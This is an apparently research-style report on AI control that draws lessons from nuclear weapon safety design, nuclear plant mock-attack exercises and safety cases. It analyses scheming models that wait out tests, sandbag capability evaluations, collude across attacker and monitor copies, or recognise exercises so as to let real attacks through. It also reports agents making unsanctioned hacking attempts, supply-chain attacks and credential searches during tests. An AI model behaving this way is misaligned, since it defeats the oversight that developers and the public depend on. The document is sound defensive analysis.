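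A numerical target may also lead engineers to stop improving a design once they meet it. Nuclear programs guard against this with rules that do not depend on a probability. Sandia's policy, as Donnell quotes it, is to make unacceptable consequences as unlikely as "reasonably practicable". For work on nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires two independent measures, each able to interrupt every credible route to an unintended detonation. If the second is missing, work can go ahead only if safety is adequate by other means and the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security approves.

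AI developers should use both kinds of rule. A numerical target is useful if it is conditional and has clear units, even before anyone knows how to prove that a system meets it. A target for the coding agent might read as follows.

> If the model is scheming and knows how the safeguards work, the chance of an unapproved release to the live service, or an unapproved transfer of code or a password out of the network, must not exceed one in 1,000 in total across all copies over the whole deployment.

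The company could arrive at one in 1,000 by tolerating a one in 100,000 chance of such an event from scheming and cautiously estimating a 1% chance that the model is scheming. If it later lowered that estimate to 0.1%, the same calculation would allow safeguards ten times weaker. The company should keep the original limit anyway, because the lower estimate might be wrong.

It should also require two independent safeguards on every route to the forbidden event. If a route has only one, a senior person outside the product team should have to approve the exception in writing, and the product team's deadline should not count as a reason to approve it.

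## Gathering evidence that the target is met

The coding agent's target allows a one in 1,000 chance of a forbidden event over the whole deployment if the model is scheming. The most direct way to check this is to run the system repeatedly and count the failures, but that takes a very large number of trials.

### How many trials a small number needs

If a safeguard fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need the safeguard to pass enough trials in a row that this probability is at most 5%.

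> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, and 3 million support a claim of at most one in a million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the first claim from 3,000 to about 4,700.

Wolfgang's estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts for one in a million is well below what this rule gives.

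The accident record is far too short to show that the target is met. By the same reasoning, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion show only that the chance per accident was below about 9%. The real bound is higher, because some of the early weapons did not have their cores inside. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning, written after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that surviving one turn of Russian roulette is "little comfort" to a player about to take another.

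### What Sandia does instead of mass testing

Donnell writes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Checking that a part will survive a severe accident often destroys the part. Full tests are too expensive, and the facilities for some of them do not exist. More tests would still not be enough, because nobody knows the full range of possible accidents. If three million strong links survived the same fire, that would provide little evidence about whether a strong link would survive the fire after being crushed in a crash.

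Engineers therefore build in parts whose behaviour they can predict from physics, such as a capacitor that melts, and use tests to check the predictions. According to Weaver, they use computers to simulate heat, electricity and mechanical damage, and physical tests to calibrate and confirm the simulations. Stevens says that Sandia's engineers stopped asking how a system would behave in a fire and began asking whether it would behave as they had predicted.

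A few tests can be informative if they measure how close a part came to failing. Suppose, with invented results, that engineers burn ten assemblies whose strong links should withstand temperatures up to 590 °C. In every test, the weak link fails while the strong link is between 150 and 210 °C. Ten passes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The temperatures are much better evidence, because every strong link was still at least 380 °C below its limit when the weak link failed and ended the danger.

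Engineers call this gap a margin. *Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2018) also defines margins by the time between the two failures and by the difference between the conditions at which each link fails. NNSA requires its laboratories to quantify margins together with their uncertainties. A margin of 380 °C is reassuring if the temperature estimates might be wrong by 50 °C, but not if they might be wrong by 400 °C.

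Helton and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty: random variation between parts and poor knowledge of a fixed value. Testing more capacitors would show how much their melting points vary, but it would not correct a mistaken belief about how unevenly a fire heats the weapon.

Engineers also use fault trees, which start from the forbidden event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The most important finding is usually a single fault that could cause the event on its own. Sandia then puts stricter controls on the design and manufacture of the parts involved.

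Stevens describes how, in 1972, the Army presented Carl Walske with an accident probability for its antiballistic missile system. Walske asked whether anyone could support the figure. Nobody spoke until Stevens said the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. He knew the Army's computer program came from someone whose earlier work at Sandia had covered only normal conditions.

A review then found a single fault in the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. If an accident connected the output of a large generator to the wrong point, the current could burn out a safety switch and trigger the launch functions. The review led to corrections. For problems that nobody could fix in time, a new rule required the warhead to stay disconnected until just before the missile went into its silo.

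Stevens had less faith in the probabilities that people attached to fault trees. Some were one in ten billion or less, although no accident data could support them. To see whether a full calculation was possible, his department ran a computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove with switches like those of early weapons. Even the stove had far too many possible failure paths to analyse.

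After production, engineers keep testing samples from the stockpile. If a defect affects a tenth of the weapons, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including a defective one. If it affects one weapon in a thousand, the chance is only about 3%. Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread problems, such as ageing, but poor at finding rare ones.

### The burned boards

Sandia discovered between 1969 and 1972 that predictions about materials can also be wrong. Its engineers wanted to write a handbook on how weapon materials behave in severe accidents, like the existing handbooks for normal conditions, a goal Stevens later called naive. The engineers spent the first two years on bare components, such as the plastic coating on copper wires, then studied circuit boards embedded in protective plastic.

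Plastic is normally an insulator, but it can conduct electricity once it chars. Every embedding plastic the engineers tested had a range of temperatures and heating times at which they had to expect short circuits between separate lines. They therefore could not rely on a circuit diagram to predict where current would flow in a fire.

In one test, testers sent a very high current through a board's ground circuit. The current charred the plastic and splattered metal, which created new paths between circuits. This contradicted earlier designers' assumption that a short circuit to ground would make a weapon a dud.

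The board was from the W72, a weapon that had just finished development. The factories had made about five for the stockpile. Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to halt production and recall those weapons, and designers added fuses to cut off high currents. One damaged board was enough to justify a recall, though no number of undamaged boards would have proved the W72 safe.

Sandia used the damaged hardware in a travelling briefing to argue for its new designs. By 1990, about 5,000 people had attended the "Burned Board" briefing, as it became known. Stevens reports that two senior officials reacted angrily when they saw the exhibit. The conference abstract *Nuclear Weapon Safety* shows that Sandia engineers were still presenting it 73 years after the first atomic bombs.

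### Why cheap trials do not settle the question for AI

Testing an AI model uses computing time but destroys nothing. At a dollar per run, 3,000 runs would cost $3,000 and 3 million would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford.

However, the coding agent's target covers a whole deployment. Testing it directly would take 3,000 complete six-month deployments without a failure, each with about 180 million actions at a rate of a million a day. The company can only test parts of a deployment, such as single tasks, and then has to argue from those results that a whole deployment would meet the target.

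The trial rule also assumes that the trials are random draws from the conditions that matter. Unlike a fire, a scheming model might violate this assumption by waiting until the test is over. If it acts only when an opportunity seems real and likely to succeed, it could pass 3,000 ordinary tasks, or a million more, and still cause harm at the first good opportunity.

### Three claims about a model

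After a series of tests without harm, a developer might make any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model did not misbehave, that it could not have succeeded if it had tried, or that someone would have caught it.

Records of the model's behaviour support the claim that it did not misbehave. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, or about one per 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

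OpenAI acknowledges that the models' ability to recognise an evaluation limits these results. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* goes further and rejects drawing any conclusions about a model's alignment from counts on everyday tasks. This seems too strong, because everyday tasks are most of what a company's agents do and the counts are reasonable evidence about those tasks, though weak evidence about what a scheming model would do with a rare opportunity.

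To claim that the model could not have succeeded, the developer needs evidence about the model's abilities and the barriers around it. Evidence about abilities goes out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes hacking tests on current commercial software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Success on the easiest tasks rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, so a developer that had relied on Sol's weakness would have needed a new argument for Astra. Evidence about a physical barrier, such as a missing network cable, lasts longer because it does not depend on the model's skill.

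To support the claim that someone would have caught the model, engineers need to test the monitors and the staff. They can plant harmful changes and count how many the monitor finds. If they plant 300 and it finds them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of changes like those. They also need to measure how long the company takes to notice and respond.

A developer can combine the three claims by multiplying, with each chance calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

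> chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it would succeed if nobody intervened × chance that nobody stops it in time

Multiplying invented figures of one in 1,000 for the chance of an attempt and one in ten for each of the other two factors gives one in 100,000. But the coding agent's target assumes a scheming model, so the company should treat an attempt as certain. That raises the result to one in 100, ten times what the target allows. A record of good behaviour does not help to meet such a target, because the target already assumes an attempt.

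### What UK AISI measured

In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran hacking tests 122 times. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the filters that normally block misuse. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

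The 8% combines runs from several models. Scientific American reports that the institute tested seven models and that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for the other nine. If each model had an equal share of the 122 runs, about 17, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in roughly half of its runs. The other five models would each have taken none in about 17 runs, which shows only that each model's rate is below about 16%.

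The runs included 19 unsanctioned actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced them all to "a few connected behaviors", so they were not 19 independent events.

The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, states that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. This does not show that the attempts were bound to fail. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious case as an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reports that the project's maintainer rejected the code, so the outcome depended on someone outside the test. The failures also do not show that the institute would have caught the agents in time. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour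 of discovering it, but the activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and the hour does not include the time taken to detect it.

In another UK AISI test, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket. Such an attack corrupts software that other people's programs rely on.

This is consistent with Astra's better results in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work, because the settings were different. But as Socket points out, those results do not show that Astra will stay within its assigned scope in every setting.

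The July rate of 8% is about 80,000 times the Walske criterion of one in a million per accident, but the two figures measure different things. The Walske criterion limits the chance of a nuclear explosion with all the weapon's safeguards in place. UK AISI measured what models did with important safeguards switched off, and the attempts failed.

A closer nuclear counterpart to the rate at which a model attempts harm would be how often an accident sends stray current to a strong link. If a model attempted harm in 8% of runs and its developer wanted no more than a one in a million chance of harm per run, the remaining safeguards could fail against no more than one attempt in 80,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 240,000 attempts without a failure.

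### When weaker numbers are enough

A defender of AI control could reply that a developer does not need to meet nuclear limits, partly because its safeguards may have to work for only a short time. A nuclear weapon may stay in service for 30 years, but a company might replace its model after six months. To keep the total risk of a forbidden event to one in 1,000, the daily chance could be as high as about one in 180,000 over six months, but no higher than about one in 11 million over 30 years.

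This argument is weaker if the replacements may also be scheming. If 60 models were used in a row for six months each, and each carried a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk over 30 years would be about 6%.

Catching a model early also reduces the numbers needed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 50% chance of exposing the model before it does any harm, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the company withdraws every copy as soon as it catches one, the chance that the model ever succeeds is 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%, however many times it tries.

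That is still 20 times the limit for the coding agent. To meet the limit with the same 50% chance of catching each attempt, the company would need to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about one in 2,000. By the trial rule, it could support that figure with 6,000 attempts that all fail, instead of the 3 million needed for one in a million.

A developer could run 6,000 attempts fairly quickly, but the results would support the figure only if the attempts were at least as good as a scheming model's and covered the moments when the safeguards were weakest.

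## Testing the safeguards against a stand-in attacker

Someone has to play the scheming model in those 6,000 attempts, and a weak stand-in will make the safeguards look better than they are. American nuclear power plants have faced this problem for decades, because their guards may never meet a real attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, describes the attackers that guards must be able to defeat, and mock attackers then raid each plant. Nuclear weapons sites hold similar exercises, but the NRC's programme is easier to study because it publishes results every year.

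### The design basis threat

The NRC calls its description of the attackers the design basis threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes it as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. Guards therefore need not prepare for a stronger attack.

The public text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who know which equipment matters and are willing to die. They may attack in one group or several, through one or more entrances. Someone inside the plant may help them by passing on information or taking part. The rule also lists vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

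The public text does not give the number of attackers, and the NRC's detailed guidance on applying the rule is secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a plant that meets the rule could stop ten attackers or fifty.

The number of attackers that nuclear plants had to defend against used to be well known. In the 1990s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it was three, plus one insider who supplied information but did not join in. This requirement had hardly changed since the 1970s, except for the addition of a vehicle bomb after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. The 11 September 2001 plot involved nearly 20 attackers.

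The NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger threat in April 2003 and wrote a revised version of that threat into its regulations in 2007. The NRC lists coordinated groups, suicide attacks and cyber threats among the additions. Congress had told the agency to consider attacks from the air, but World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revised rule left air attacks out. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the NRC held in 2003 that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat.

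The design basis threat describes what the guards are responsible for, which may be less than what an enemy could do. That limit is fair to guards, who cannot shoot down an airliner. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) called for a better process for setting the threat. The NRC had departed from its own threat assessment staff's recommendations, and GAO thought the process made it appear that the NRC had based its decision on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

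### The two phases of a mock attack

A force-on-force exercise tests whether a plant can defeat the design basis threat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency ran these exercises in 2025.

In the first phase, inspectors walk around the site, study the guards' positions and plans, and rehearse attacks on a mock-up of the plant. With help from members of the US Special Operations Command, they then write attack scenarios to test possible weaknesses. In the second phase, mock attackers carry out the scenarios. They try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

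The inspectors' two visits are about two weeks apart. In between, the attackers rehearse, and the plant's owner receives the scenarios so its staff can prepare instructions for the exercise controllers, who act as referees. The owner can also object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

Security engineers usually measure a guard force by multiplying two probabilities.

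> chance of stopping an attack = chance of interrupting it × chance of defeating the attackers once interrupted

To interrupt an attack, the guards have to notice it and confront the attackers before they reach their goal. If guards interrupt 90% of attacks and win 80% of the fights that follow, they stop 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of attacks. Even if better alarms let them interrupt every attack, the guards would stop only 80%.

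The same measure works for the coding agent. Interrupting it means acting on an alarm before any harm occurs, and defeating it means that it loses its access. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff interrupted agents without defeating them when they removed exposed credentials but the agents soon got back onto the internet.

Two exercises every three years are too few to measure these probabilities well at a single plant. A plant that stopped 72% of attacks would pass both exercises about 52% of the time. The results for all plants together are more informative.

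### What the exercises have found

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that processes weapons-usable uranium. Each should have included two exercises, but bad weather and a government shutdown cancelled three. Of the remaining 33, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In the marginal case, the attackers "destroyed" some of their target equipment but not enough to cause the damage they wanted. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

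Earlier results were far worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. He writes that the NRC supplied the attackers, but the agency's inspector general found that the industry supplied them, often using guards from the plant under test or from other plants. If so, the results look even worse, because some plants failed to stop attackers who were themselves plant guards.

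Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants each year. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises in eight years, with none in two of those years. If it held about 18 inspections a year, the rate would be about 6% per inspection, which suggests that Lyman's lower figure is closer. At either rate, guards have improved a great deal, even though they are now tested against a stronger threat.

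The exercises are still useful. The NRC says they reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in written security plans. However, the NRC has been surprisingly lenient when guards fail to protect a reactor in an exercise, and has treated every such ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of very low significance.

### Guards who had seen the test

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes weapon parts and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards defeated all four mock attacks staged against it. This made the site manager suspicious, because computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two of them decisively.

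He asked for an investigation. The Department of Energy inspector general's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the guards taking part had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The inspector general concluded that the results were "tainted" and unreliable.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and that guards had disabled the sensors that register simulated gunshots, for instance by putting the batteries in backwards or covering the sensors with mud. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut,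 denied leaking anything and said colleagues might have mistaken training on the site's weakest points for advance warning.

A test at Y-12 was compromised again in 2012, this time a test of the guards' knowledge. After a security breach that July, the government sent the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. Shift captains and their subordinates then used it as a "training aid", according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The guards said they had not noticed the document's headline, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". They also said they had not meant to cheat, which the inspector general found questionable but could not disprove.

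The 2003 case came to light because the site had a prediction to compare with the result. Without one, four wins out of four would have looked like good news. An AI developer can take the same precaution with little effort by writing down, before each test, how often it expects the safeguards to fail. If they do much better than predicted, the developer has reason to check for a leak.

### One company on both sides

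At about the same time, the NRC was looking for better mock attackers, because its trial exercises had shown that they did not always fight as well as a credible enemy would. The agency decided to set standards for a trained national team and let the industry provide it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the job to Wackenhut, which also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

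POGO, a group that monitors government contracting, complained of a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut supplied both the mock attackers and the guards, so it would embarrass itself in front of its customers if the attackers won.

*NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, found that the trade association and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to separate the attackers from the guards, and that the NRC's inspectors had precautions that appeared sufficient to detect irregularities. But nobody could guarantee complete separation, or be certain that details of the scenarios did not pass between the two sides. The company's promises were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them.

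The industry worried instead that a single team of attackers would get so much practice that it would eventually exceed the design basis threat, the most capable attack a plant is legally required to defend against. Testing a plant against such a team would be unfair, although it would also show how much protection the plant had beyond that requirement.

The attackers still come from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one team, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage another. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both.

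### Plants that will run their own tests

In April 2026 the NRC decided to give plants more control. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, it will only observe one exercise that the plant conducts itself. Until then, plants may write the detailed scenarios, but the NRC will still choose the targets and approve the finished scenarios. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective.

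Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said plant staff know their buildings better than the agency does, so their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic. He expects that without labels, both sides will think about what they can learn instead of who won.

In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Lyman compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they violate the NRC's duty to Congress. The law requires the agency to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

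NRC staff had anticipated part of this criticism. Their *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) acknowledges that a larger role for plants could raise doubts about independence. The staff also plan to limit how many features of the design basis threat a single exercise can include, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. This should keep the scenarios reasonable for private guards, but the staff concede that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat.

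Groom has a point about labels. People have a reason to hide weaknesses if losing an exercise means losing money or reputation, as it could at Y-12, where Wackenhut's fee depended partly on its performance. But the labels also produced the only figures that outsiders could follow from year to year. Without them, the public would struggle to see a return to the failure rates of the 1990s. AI developers could hold both frequent informal exercises for learning and a few independent ones whose results they publish.

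### A red team in place of a scheming model

In a control evaluation, the developer sets up a copy of the working system that is not connected to anything real. The red team, which can be people or a model, takes the agent's place with the same tools and permissions and tries to cause an event that the "never" statement forbids. The safeguards run as they would in normal use, and engineers count how often the red team succeeds.

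The comparison with force-on-force exercises that follows is this report's own. It suggests four things to check before trusting the count.

The NRC sets the design basis threat for every plant, but an AI developer usually writes the rules for its own red team. The developer may be tempted to choose an attacker that its safeguards can already stop, and GAO suspected something similar in the NRC's case. This is harder to do if the developer describes the attacker in writing before designing the safeguards. For the coding agent, the description might read as follows:

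> The safeguards must hold against a model as capable as any the company plans to run in the next six months. The model knows how every safeguard works but has none of the keys. All its copies share one aim and can wait for a good moment to act. One employee may approve all of the model's requests without reading them.

The careless employee corresponds to the inside help in the NRC's rule. The company should also state openly which threats it has left out, as the NRC did with air attack, and name the people responsible for dealing with them. One such threat is a foreign government that breaks in and steals the model.

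The NRC found that its early mock attackers were not good enough stand-ins. A human red team may also fall short by being slower than the model and missing flaws that the model would find. But it may also be stronger than the model, because it can practise against the safeguards and see what happens, whereas a scheming model might have to succeed on its first try. If the developer cannot match the two exactly, it should prefer a red team that is too strong. It may then use more protection than it needs, but it is less likely to be surprised by the next model.

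A red team that reports to the product manager has an incentive not to find many flaws just before a release. An outside contractor that hopes for more work may have a similar incentive. Government testers such as UK AISI have less to lose from finding flaws.

A software developer who uses copies of one model as both the attacker and the monitor is also in a position much like Wackenhut's. If the copies have the same blind spots, the attacker may never think of the changes the monitor would miss. If the model is scheming, the attacker could deliberately choose changes that the monitor will catch, and the safeguards would then get an excellent score.

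Danielle Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, complained that plants learned of their exercises 8 to 12 weeks ahead. Plants need some warning so that real guards don't shoot at mock attackers, but a software company can test its staff without notice. It can also avoid the mistake made at Y-12 by keeping some attacks secret from the engineers who build the monitor. If they adjust the monitor until it catches a particular set of attacks and then test it on the same set, a nearly perfect result will be almost no evidence that it can catch other attacks.

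### An attacker that improves with every model

The design basis threat hardly changed between the 1970s and 2001. That proved too slow even for human attackers, who do not become several times more capable in a few months. AI models can improve much faster, as the jump from Sol to Astra in Irregular's hacking tests showed.

Suppose the coding agent's safeguards interrupt 90% of a red team's attempts and defeat 80% of those, stopping 72% overall. If a new model can hide its work well enough to halve the interruption rate, the same safeguards stop only 36%. Last year's result is then of little use, just as exercises against three attackers were of little use to nuclear sites after 2001. The company therefore has to repeat the evaluation for every new model before giving it any access.

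The developer has one advantage over a power plant: it can have the untrusted model itself play the attacker, while a plant cannot use real terrorists in its exercise. The stand-in then has exactly the right abilities, but the test is realistic only if the model uses them.

A scheming model that played the attacker could hold back, as some models have done on capability tests, so that the company would relax its safeguards. To guard against this, the company can train a copy of the model to succeed at the exercise, since a model that holds back will earn less reward. It can also compare the model's results with those of skilled people. If people using a weaker model succeed more often than the stronger model does alone, the stronger model may be holding back.

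### A model that recognises the exercise

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines a control evaluation less than it undermines a test of good behaviour. In a control evaluation, the attacker is supposed to attack, and evaluators measure whether the safeguards stop it.

But recognising the exercise can still make the result misleading if one of the safeguards is an untrusted model. An untrusted monitor is in the same position as the guards at Y-12. If it can tell the exercise from a real attack, it can catch everything the red team tries and then let the real attack through.

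As an invented example, suppose a monitor recognises 80% of exercises as exercises. It catches 95% of the harmful changes in the exercises it recognises and 60% in the rest. The company would measure a catch rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. If the monitor never mistakes a real attack for an exercise, it would catch only 60% of real attacks and miss 40%, instead of the 12% the company expected.

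This can happen even if the monitor isn't hostile. Human reviewers also read more carefully when they know someone is checking them, so the company should test its staff with and without warning and rely on the lower score. To test a model, engineers can hide planted changes among ordinary work, compare the results with those from an obvious test, and treat a large gap as a warning in itself.

Frequent exercises also help if the monitor cannot tell them from real attacks. If 99 of every 100 harmful changes it sees are planted, a monitor that lets one through will almost certainly be caught. The company then needs real attacks to look like possible exercises, which is easier than making every exercise look real. However, a more capable monitor will be better at telling them apart, so a method that fooled one model may not fool its successor.

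### Safeguards that do not depend on the attacker

Weapon designers try to avoid having to predict the attacker. Sandia National Laboratories says it applies "threat-independent design principles" to the security of the weapon itself, because adversaries' abilities keep changing. Sandia does not explain these principles in public, so outsiders cannot judge how independent of the threat they are.

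This approach relies on a property of the weapon instead of an estimate of the enemy. A weapon that destroys its own critical parts when someone opens it protects itself equally well against ten attackers or twenty, whereas guards who can defeat ten may lose to twenty. The protection probably still depends somewhat on the attackers, since those with better tools might disable the mechanism first. Sandia describes its designs as complementary to the physical security around the weapon, so it does not expect them to replace the guards.

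An AI developer can apply the same idea by asking whether each safeguard would still work if the model were far more capable. A monitor probably would not, because it has to recognise what the model is doing. An engineer's judgement probably would not either, because a more capable model can write a more convincing explanation. A missing network cable would still prevent a direct connection, and a signature check would still reject an unsigned change.

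A limit on how much data can leave a network is another candidate. Suppose a company's network lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave the machines that run a model, and the model's files take up 1,000 gigabytes. However clever the model is, it would need 1,000 days to copy itself out through that network. This holds only if the model cannot change the limit, so the company should enforce the limit in equipment that the model cannot reach. The limit would not keep a password from leaking, because a password takes up only a few dozen bytes.

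AI control can be only partly threat-independent, because no fixed rule can judge the coding agent's changes. To test the safeguards that judge those changes, the company needs a description of the attacker and a red team to play it, and it has to repeat the exercise with each new model. It needs to retest a threat-independent safeguard only when someone changes the safeguard or the equipment around it.

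## Having the safety argument reviewed and kept up to date

Someone has to notice when a safeguard changes, which is hard unless the company has written down what its safety depends on. Nuclear weapon engineers start this record during design, and assessors keep challenging it until the weapon is dismantled. OpenAI adopted a similar practice for its training runs in autumn 2026.

### The paper trail of a weapon

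The first document is the safety theme, a short statement of how the design will keep the weapon safe. For Wolfgang's notional warhead, the theme might be that two strong links keep current away from the detonators until fire has melted the capacitor the detonators need. Donnell calls the theme the "what" of the design. Designers then work out the "how" by tracing each requirement from the whole weapon down to the parts that have to meet it.

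The nuclear safety specification explains how the independent safety subsystems fit together and how the weapon meets its numerical limits and other safety requirements in every environment from the factory to retirement.

Designers label the parts that safety depends on "Pentagon S". Changes to these parts go through stricter control, and the factory checks their materials and manufacture more closely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier offers a cheaper capacitor that works just as well but melts at 350 °C instead of 150 °C. The weapon would still pass every reliability test. But if the strong link fails at 590 °C, the margin between the capacitor melting and the strong link failing would shrink from 440 °C to 240 °C. Because of the designation, even an engineer who has never heard of the thermal race would have to send the change for review.

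According to *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018), the designers then assert that the weapon is safe, but they cannot prove it by testing. About 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one subsystem meets its failure limit of one in a thousand, and only for one set of conditions. So the assertion also depends on expert judgement, and experts can misjudge their own work.

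The safety department that Sandia formed in 1968 therefore challenges the assertion. It has its own funding and managers, reports directly to Sandia's executives, and can question any aspect of a weapon's safety from design to dismantlement. The assessors' own managers write their performance reviews, so a designer cannot use a bad review to punish them for an awkward question. According to Donnell, only the designers have to "prove the design is safe", and everyone else's job is to challenge them.

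Sandia employs both the assessors and the designers, so it is still reviewing its own work. The assessors also take part in safety studies by the Energy and Defense departments, which do not design the parts. At the end, officials issue a statement that the weapon is fit for specified uses from a given date, and list any limitations and exceptions.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

AI developers' closest equivalent to a nuclear safety specification is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise flats have since adopted it.

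For the coding agent, the main claim could be that the whole deployment meets its target of one in 1,000. Part of the argument might be that every route to the live service passes through both a network block and a signature check, and that the two share no password or server. The evidence would include the tests for shared dependencies and the red team's 6,000 failed attempts. The company would also have to state its assumptions, such as that the agent holds no signing key and that the red team was at least as capable as the agent. If an assumption turns out to be false, the claim loses its support even though the test results haven't changed.

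A safety argument can easily leave out the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published AI framework, which gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack but did not explain how the evidence supported it. Without that reasoning, a reader cannot judge whether the test results apply to untested conditions.

Their main criticism is that AI safety cases depart from established practice by coming too late. Most try to justify a finished model by showing that it does nothing bad in tests. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a lack of crashes in trials is only part of the argument. They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves what the company had already decided to do.

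This is a fair criticism of arguments built mainly on tests of a finished model. It applies less to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal that asked developers to justify developing a system as well as releasing it. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers know which design decisions make a wing strong, while AI developers do not yet know which training decisions prevent scheming. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a wing.

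Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, objects to safety cases altogether. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection has some merit, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Sandia has the same problem with its designers, and deals with it by paying other people to look for the flaws.

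### What OpenAI has put in place

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

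*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026) describes how the review should work. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report on its weaknesses, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

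The dissent report resembles the challenge from Sandia's assessors, but the guidelines, as Bu describes them, do not give its author separate funding or a separate manager. A junior researcher might hesitate to write a harsh report about a colleague's project. As one remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AI project would have a surrogate present a dissenter's concerns so that the dissenter could stay anonymous.

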